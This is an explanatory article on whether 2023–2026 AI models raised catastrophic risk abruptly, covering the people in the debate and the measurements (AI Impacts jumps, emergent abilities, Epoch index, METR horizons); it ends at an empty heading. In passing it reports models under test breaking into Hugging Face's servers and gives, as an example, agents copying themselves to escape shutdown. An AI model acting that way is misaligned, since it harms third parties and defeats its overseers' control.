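# Whether recent generative AI models mark a jump in catastrophic risk, and which near-term harms x-risk advocates put first

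## The two questions and the people who argue about them

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce new text, images, sound or code, using patterns learned from very large collections of existing material. The most familiar is ChatGPT, a chatbot that will write an essay or a cover letter on request. As companies have made these models more capable, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and executives have warned that AI could kill all humans or permanently take away their control over their future. Other people who study the technology find the warning far-fetched, or think it draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing.

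This debate involves two questions. The first is whether the models released between GPT-4 in 2023 and the agent systems of 2026 raised the risk of catastrophe abruptly or only continued a trend. The second is which nearer harms, such as mass persuasion, cyberattacks, biological weapons, job loss and the concentration of power, deserve attention alongside the long-term threat, and why. People often argue as if answering one question settled the other.

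### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. An *agent* is a system in which a model uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. A programmer might give an agent a bug report in the evening and find in the morning that it has traced the fault, rewritten the code and run the tests.

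*Existential risk*, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow because AI watched everyone would count, even if no one died. *Catastrophic risk* is broader and includes any harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths, whether or not humanity recovers. A laboratory-made plague that killed fifty million people and then died out would be catastrophic but not existential.

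A *near-term harm* is one that current AI systems, or those likely within a few years, cause or could cause, such as a telephone scam in the cloned voice of a relative. Near-term harms can also be catastrophic, as an attack on a power grid next year might be. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways people cannot stop or reverse. For example, a group of agents might copy themselves onto computers around the world and keep running after their developer tried to shut them down. Many people who fear this are thinking of *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best human minds.

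The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, sorts these dangers by cause rather than by date. Malicious use covers scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control. Systemic risks include upheaval in the labour market.

### A short chronology

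- In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought generative models to the general public.
- In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and two open letters followed that spring, one asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems and the other calling extinction from AI a global priority.
- In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.
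- On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company shared it only with invited partners, a break with earlier practice that Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, discussed the next day.
- On 21 July 2026, the date of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code.
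- On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, four days after the researcher Jacob Coxon had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

### Why one answer does not settle the other

In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026), a sceptic, writes risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that thing is to the hazard. The formula helps separate the two questions. Asking whether risk has jumped means comparing R for one kind of harm at two dates. Ranking harms means comparing R for several kinds of harm at the same date, then asking which of them anyone can do something about. A risk can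 therefore rank near the bottom even after growing many times over, or stay at the top for years without growing.

A person who thought in 2022 that AI had a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity this century might now put the chance at one in ten thousand. Her estimate has risen a hundredfold, but she may still spend her career on the problem of software that screens job applicants unfairly. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths, so she needs a reason beyond the arithmetic for her choice. She might distrust estimates of such small probabilities, see no way to lower this one, or believe that people society already treats badly should come first.

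It is just as consistent to see no jump in risk and still put extinction first. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported Coxon's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. Someone who had given the same estimate every year since 2015 would see no jump, but would have good reason to put extinction first. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, takes a milder position of this kind. He finds that model performance still follows predictable curves and that societies have absorbed every earlier technological upheaval, and he expects the same of AI in the typical case. Yet he compares its worst outcomes to those of nuclear weapons, and wants staged releases and independent audits for the most dangerous uses.

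In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He names cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption as risks alongside loss of control.

### Who argues

The label *x-risk advocate* covers any person or group that publicly argues for making existential risk from AI a leading priority. This includes both people who want to outlaw superintelligence and people who are trying to build it.

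Campaigners are the easiest group to identify. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, now calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". By the institute's count, 134,015 people have signed its petition. When the petition appeared in October 2025, Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) named Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among its backers. The coalition is politically broad, but we can infer little about what each signatory fears from their support for a ban.

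Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio head the list of first signatories in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Their warnings carry weight because both did founding work on the neural networks behind today's models. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which is more guarded than the petition he signed. The report found early signs of some of the abilities that a loss of control would require, but not at a level that would make it possible, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". It dates from February 2026, before Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face.

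Company leaders who warn about AI while building it are the hardest group to place. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and both sell frontier models. Amodei defends this as a middle way. He argues that abstaining would deny people the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, and that rushing would be reckless. Coxon, who had worked for both companies, thinks neither is acting responsibly. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, took a position in between and petitioned the US government in July to help set the pace of automated AI development.

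Critics point out that these warnings are also good for business. According to *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), talk of extinction advertises the product as immensely powerful and attracts recruits and investors. It can also steer lawmakers towards rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and away from present disputes over copyright or surveillance. Benthall noted that the warnings of September 2026 came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. When Amodei proposed in June that governments should be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted renewed accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its lead or seek publicity. Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, treating the whole extinction story as something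 the industry has imposed on everyone else.

Amodei acknowledges the charges of hype and regulatory capture (the bending of rules to suit the firms they govern). He also says that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase his critics could use against him. An executive's commercial interest is a good reason to discount what he says about the danger of his own product, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The criticism also applies less well to some of the people giving the warning, such as Coxon, who left the industry.

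AI ethics researchers study harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions in hiring or policing, the mistreatment of workers, and the loss of privacy. Much of their work appears at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI safety researchers treat alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want, as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Some journalists share the ethics researchers' priorities. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), argues that people don't have to wait for a catastrophe to see AI do serious damage. On this view, exaggeration about AI is part of the harm because it has encouraged armies and hospitals to use systems that aren't ready.

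The last group is sceptical of AI exceptionalism, the idea that AI is so unlike earlier technologies that ordinary experience and institutions can't cope with it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, expects countermeasures to keep pace with each new danger, as they have before. For instance, he expects a personal AI assistant to screen out manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prospect of extinction by 2030, but he thinks AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks, and that the fixation on the end of the world has made matters worse.

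Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Hinton and Narayanan are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Kapoor and Atoosa Kasirzadeh are among its writers. Kasirzadeh is a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind who studies the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety.

### "Near-term" against "long-term"

Press coverage tends to divide the people in this debate into two camps, one worried about present injustice and the other about future extinction, a division that Bristow and colleagues call a false binary. They first object to the terms. "Near-term" is a poor name for bias and inequality, which will be around for a long time, and it can make people who care about them sound short-sighted. "Long-term" is also misleading if a failure to control AI could do serious harm within ten years.

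Their second argument is that people disagree on many separate points, including whether generative AI marks a step change in capability, whether companies profit from talk of extinction, whether the power of those companies is undemocratic, and whether openly available models are dangerous. Positions on these points may correlate with the two camps, but many people hold combinations that fit neither. Both the left and the right include people who believe in uncontrollable AI and people who don't.

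Bristow and colleagues trace the quarrel largely to one question, whether developers will be able to build agents nobody can control. Safety researchers generally think they eventually will, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values. Safety work mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics work gives priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

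Open hostility between the two fields is rare, at least in research papers. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 were openly confrontational. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a narrow technical paper that never mentions the other field also gets the lowest engagement score, and its authors may have had no reason to bring the subject up. The count also leaves out opinion columns and social media, where much of the fighting takes place.

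*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), in a version updated in September 2026, uses several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast had said about AI. It then compares optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones to find exactly where they differ. In 7,526 of 9,182 pairs, the conclusions directly contradicted each other. On average, about 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and only 11% about values. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

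This fits what Bristow and colleagues say about the likelihood of uncontrollable agents, but it is weaker evidence about values. The models had to infer many of the speakers' values, which often go unstated, and the guests on one technology podcast are a narrow sample. More importantly, the comparison is between optimists and pessimists about a single danger. Nobody in it had to choose between preventing extinction and helping people whom AI is harming today, and two people with identical forecasts could still disagree about that choice.

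## What would count as a discontinuity

People have to agree on what an abrupt advance would look like before they can settle whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is right about the pace of AI. Writers on AI use *step change* to mean a jump in level, a change of slope or a threshold effect, and a person can be right about one of these and wrong about the other two.

### Jumps, bends and thresholds

A jump in level, or *discontinuity*, is a sudden rise to well above the earlier trend. On a graph of capability against time, the line climbs steadily, jumps, and then continues at its old slope from a higher level. If the best models have been gaining 10 points a year on some scale and a new one scores 20 points above the trend, it has arrived two years early. People then have two fewer years to prepare for that level than expected, and they could not have predicted this from the earlier scores.

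A *change of slope* is a lasting rise in the rate of progress without a leap. Nothing looks unusual when it starts, but plans based on the old rate fall further and further behind. If a worrying level of capability is 30 points away, a field that gains 10 points a year reaches it in three years, and a field that gains 20 reaches it in eighteen months.

A *threshold effect* occurs when capability rises smoothly but some outcome that people care about stays nearly flat until capability passes a certain level, then rises sharply. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is an example. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, their speed had no effect on the record for crossing the ocean, which belonged to ships. Once a plane had the range, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone could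 have predicted this jump by tracking the range of aeroplanes, but not from crossing times alone.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models the idea mathematically. Loss is zero while a parameter α stays below a critical value, and can be enormous once α exceeds it. The chance of a catastrophe is then roughly the chance that α exceeds that value, so a small change near the critical value matters far more than a large one elsewhere. However, Perrier assumes that the threshold exists and leaves open what α would be in a real AI system. Candidates include computing power and the strength of people's attempts to break the system's safeguards.

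CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argues in its textbook that continuous progress gives people more warning and makes it easier to regulate in time. That is true compared with a jump in capability, but capability can also rise continuously past a threshold and surprise everyone who was watching only the outcome.

### Counting a jump in years

The fullest attempt to measure jumps in past technology is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last revised substantially in 2020. It states the size of a jump in years of earlier progress:

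size of jump = (new level − last level) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last measurement

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years early.

AI Impacts looked at 38 trends and found at least one jump of ten or more years of progress in 20 of them. Many of these jumps might have been accidents of patchy data. The researchers judged ten events to be *robust* jumps of more than a century, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

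| Event | What leapt | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
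| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them, so these figures overstate how often technology jumps. Even so, only 1.4% of new data points in an average trend were large, robust jumps.

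Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a ten-year jump. One was the error rate in a yearly image-recognition contest, which AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom, won in 2012. The other was the playing strength of chess programs, for which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* records a jump of slightly over five years in 2007. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people at most intellectual work.) It makes more sense to measure jumps in AI in months, because a ten-year cut-off works less well for language models than for structures like the pyramids. Less than four years separate GPT-4 from the models of late 2026, so a frontier model could arrive a full year early, upset everyone's plans and still fall far short of the cut-off for the table above.

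The formula's second weakness is that its answer depends heavily on the baseline. Before 1986, the highest known superconducting temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the 1987 jump of just under 60 kelvin equaled about 140 years of progress. Progress then sped up to 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate the same jump would have equaled about ten years. The *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve, which fits the Royal Navy's ships rather well. The answer also depends on which quantity is measured. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in energy per kilogram, but on the weak evidence available they were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive energy.

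Superconductors also show that a jump and a change of slope can happen together. In 14 of the 15 trends whose pace changed sharply, at least one of those changes coincided with a jump, although the researchers noticed this at a glance and did not test it. Printing is closer to a change of slope alone. Soon after the press appeared, the doubling time of book output in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, while the jump at that date was not much bigger than those in neighbouring centuries.

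### Finding a bend

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) test for a change in the slope of AI progress. They merge many benchmark scores into one number per model, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and plot the best models against time. Then they choose a breakpoint, fit a straight line on each side, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means progress has doubled in speed.

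One difficulty is that the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one depends on the choice of breakpoint. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and the first five score 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, a steady 10 points a year. The sixth scores 135. If the breakpoint is the model that scored 120, the later line climbs 30 points a year and the ratio is 3. The ratio falls to 2 if the breakpoint is one model earlier, and to 1.6 if it is two models earlier.

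It is also not yet clear whether the trend's slope has changed. By the AI Impacts formula, the model that scored 135 points is one year early. If its successor scores 140, progress has returned to its old rate and the surprise was a jump in level. If the successor scores 150, the slope probably changed. One score after the break is not enough to distinguish the two, and the difference matters a good deal for forecasts of the next two years.

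Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. At a realistic level of noise, it detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations where the speed had not changed, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. This is probably partly because the method can place the break anywhere, so it picks the point where random variation looks most like a change in speed. The researchers recommend using it as an alarm that prompts a closer look. On data from real models, it found a break in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2.

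In April 2026 the same method produced a more dramatic result in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint. According to the notes headed *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the earlier slope was between 14.8 and 15.7 points a year for every breakpoint Anthropic used. The later slope was 28.8 or 29.6 with the break at either of two older models, but 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview. With that break, Mythos Preview is the only later model, so the slope depends on its score alone, and Anthropic describes the uncertainty in that score as quite large.

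All three ratios are well above 1, which supports a bend more strongly than the highest ratio supports a fourfold acceleration. Anthropic also refitted its scale at each earlier release date, using only what it would have known at the time, to check whether every new model looks like a break when it is new. It said it could not tell whether the steeper trend would continue. Anthropic later reported, in July, that Claude Opus 5 was also above the old line, with no sign of a further bend. In September, it placed Claude Mythos 5.1 on roughly the same trend as the models since Mythos Preview.

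The cause of a bend can't be determined from the bend alone. Anthropic attributed this one to advances by its human researchers, but kept most of its evidence confidential.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much of the argument about whether AI progress comes in jumps has concerned *emergent abilities*. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They plotted performance against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then did clearly better than chance. The scores of Google's LaMDA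 models rose sharply at about 10²³.

One of their cases shows how negative results can mislead. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, when given one example. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training was the cause. Google's later model PaLM had the same general design but used roughly eight times the training compute, and it did better than chance. If the task had been a dangerous one, GPT-3's failure would have been falsely reassuring.

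In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, put the blame on the scoring. Language models write in tokens, which are words, digits or fragments of words. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and that a task counts as solved only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are independent of each other, the score is

accuracy ≈ p^L

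A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 11% of the time (0.80 to the tenth power). At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. The second improvement in per-step accuracy is half the size of the first but raises the final score by about as much. A model that gets each step right half the time completes about one task in a thousand, so it will usually score zero on a test of a hundred such tasks. Gradual improvement from 50% to 80% per step can therefore look like no progress followed by a sudden new ability.

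Longer tasks make the effect stronger. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a fifty-step task only 8% of the time, and raising per-step accuracy to 99% raises that to 61%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. They also assume that the model never goes back to correct a mistake, though agents now often do.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wholly correct answers, the leap disappeared and performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added many more questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities other researchers had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring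 rules, both all-or-nothing. They then produced leaps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by giving credit only if a network got a whole set of pictures right.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that exact-match scoring could make steady gains look like emergence. A smoother measure, the probability a model gives to the right answer, was improving even while the headline scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also emerged on tasks with a single short answer, and because the smoother measure did not let them predict when the headline score would take off. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) added evidence for the first objection. It tested models at successive stages of training, using two graded scores alongside ordinary accuracy. All three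 took off only after the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen below a certain level, which suggests that smoother scoring does not remove every jump.

A more practical reply is that some real goals need every step to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a bridge that is 95% correct may fall down. If the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters in practice, a jump in it is not a mirage, even if per-step accuracy rose smoothly. Harm can work the same way when it needs a whole chain of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues concede something similar when they write that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they do not claim that real emergence is impossible.

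Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly narrowed the disagreement. In tests of 19 models on multi-step reasoning problems, *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports scores near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations, then a sudden surge. A simple trend line fitted to the weaker models predicted how the stronger ones would do at every intermediate step and failed only at the last. In one set of problems that last step was plain division, so accumulated errors are a likelier explanation for the surge than a new ability. Two reviews of the debate don't reach a verdict. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under one score but rises smoothly under another, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that it depends on the task and on what counts as mastering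 it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

The clearest recent illustration is ExploitBench, a computer security test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It gives partial credit for up to 16 stages, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. In figures that Anthropic published in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6 stages when the testers urged it to keep trying, and the more capable Claude Mythos 5 averaged 10.8. The average not quite doubled, but the number of complete attacks across all runs rose from 2 to 132. Someone who counted only complete attacks would have seen a danger appear where there had been almost none, even though the stages showed a large but ordinary improvement.

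### Full benchmarks and rare releases

The scores themselves can mislead in both directions. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right, and from then on it cannot register a jump. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as an S-shaped curve,

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets how steep the curve is, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Set α to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a gain of two units takes it to 88%. For a model that starts four units above the difficulty, the same gain moves the score from 98.2% to 99.8%, a change that a few mistakes in the answer key could hide. The bottom of the curve is just as flat, so a model can improve for years on a very hard test without scoring, and then seem to wake up.

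Combining many benchmarks into one score helps only while some of them are hard enough to challenge the model being tested. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which is a large part of why the model's score was so uncertain. Anthropic also had a suite of AI research tests. By July, all but one of the suite's tasks with a maximum score had stopped distinguishing between recent generations of models, and Anthropic no longer relied on the suite to rule out dangerous capability.

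Infrequent releases cause the opposite error, making steady progress look like a jump. If a company's models improve by one point a month but it releases one only once a year, its customers see a leap of twelve points. The AI Impacts formula guards against this by subtracting the months elapsed from the months of progress, so twelve months of progress in twelve months is a jump of zero. Gaps between models of different sizes can mislead in a similar way. In the Korean study, the surge falls between two models, the second trained on three times as much text as the first. With no model between them, it is unclear how steep the climb was.

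How far a model is ahead of the trend depends partly on which date is used for it. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before its announcement. Using the February date puts the model six weeks further ahead of the trend, unless earlier models are also dated from when their developers first used them.

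## What capability measurements show since 2024

Two measurements cover enough models and years to test for jumps in general capability and changes in its rate of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and the time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete. Both have risen roughly twice as fast in recent years as before.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

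Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, says most benchmarks last only one to three years before the best models saturate them. To compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, the group uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It uses the S-shaped curve of Ho and colleagues to find the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best reproduce all the known scores.

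Suppose model A gets 50% on an easy test. Model B gets 95% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one, and model C gets 95% on the hard one. If the curve has a steepness of 1, going from 50% to 95% takes about three units of ability. B is therefore about three units above A, and C is about six units above A, even if A and C never take the same test. Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

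Epoch AI used data from 1 September 2026 to fit separate straight lines to record-setting models that reason step by step and those that don't. The line for the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises 6 points a year. The line for the thirteen reasoning models that have set records since September 2024 rises 14 points a year.

The reasoning line also starts almost five points above the non-reasoning line at that date, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. That suggests a small jump as well as faster progress, but the evidence for the jump is weaker. The earliest model on the reasoning line, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024, within Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next non-reasoning record, which extended to nearly 138. o1 was the first to score clearly above the old trend, with 142.7 in December, and reasoning models have followed the steeper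 line for most of the time since.

GPT-4 is harder to judge because this series begins with it. It scored 126.2 in March 2023, some 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no rival beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. One would expect a long wait for the next record after a jump, but the size of that jump can't be measured in months without a trend from before 2023.

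The newest scores may mark a second break in the trend. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, almost exactly on the trend line. No model in Epoch's data beat it up to mid-August, and by then the record was two points below the line. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Extended to November, the line is at about 168, with a prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. GPT-6 Astra was therefore slightly above the line, while Fable 5.2 is about six points, or five months, ahead of it, at the upper edge of that interval. A single score that high could be chance, a jump or the start of a steeper trend.

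The acceleration of 2024 may also be narrower than a "general capability" index suggests. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found a speed-up in three measures of progress, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. It found none in WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a speed-up. Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, because computers can check the answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

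Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection. Nobody has shown that a point of AI capability is the same improvement everywhere on its scale, the way a degree Celsius is the same warming anywhere on the thermometer. If points above 140 are easier to gain than points below it, steady progress will look like acceleration. That is a good reason not to read much into a perfectly straight line, and not to say that one model is some percentage more capable than another. But a distorted scale would make every company's models appear to speed up at the same score, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's appeared to speed up at different scores.

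### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose full name is Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures ability in human working time. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve of this kind to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

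Here t is how long the task takes a person, b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is eight hours and b is two thirds, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time a person would take, not the model's running time, which may be a few minutes.

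METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, a little over a threefold increase a year. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

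An analysis of an earlier METR update, *METR Time Horizons*, also found growth of about tenfold a year, but projected that it would slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies couldn't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total spending on computing. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

The measurements show weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor, of the "normal technology" school, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on work that is hard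 to score, but there is no comparable doubling time for it.

Horizons also look shorter inside companies. On 18 November OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By that measure the 50% horizon is at most a few hours. Naam (2026) finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at a stricter 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. Shorter horizons alone could mean that the same trend started later, but slower growth suggests that METR's tenfold yearly rate doesn't apply to ordinary research.

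### Claude Mythos Preview

Epoch's September data do not include the invitation-only Mythos Preview. The evidence for a jump came from Anthropic's own version of the index, which mixes internal and public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its earlier models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead at that rate.

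Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, but it scored only about one point above the trend line, within the usual scatter. Mythos Preview's five-month lead over the trend doesn't fit a general acceleration very well when Opus 4.7 had almost no lead. Anthropic's slope ratios, which varied widely with the choice of breakpoint, did not settle whether progress had accelerated either.

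One possible explanation is model size. According to leaked documents, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus series. A company that moves up a size may get a one-off gain and then improve at its old pace. If that happened here, Anthropic's underlying rate of progress did not change, and Opus 4.7 was on the earlier trend because it was a model of the usual size.

Another objection is that Anthropic chose the benchmarks. It could have tuned its models to its internal tests, even unintentionally, and made them look better than they were. Epoch's public scores provide a check on this. Anthropic's best score there rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 24 points a year until Fable 5.2 in November 2026. These rates are rough because they use only the end points, but they show that Anthropic's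 models improved faster in the second period on a scale the company does not control.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

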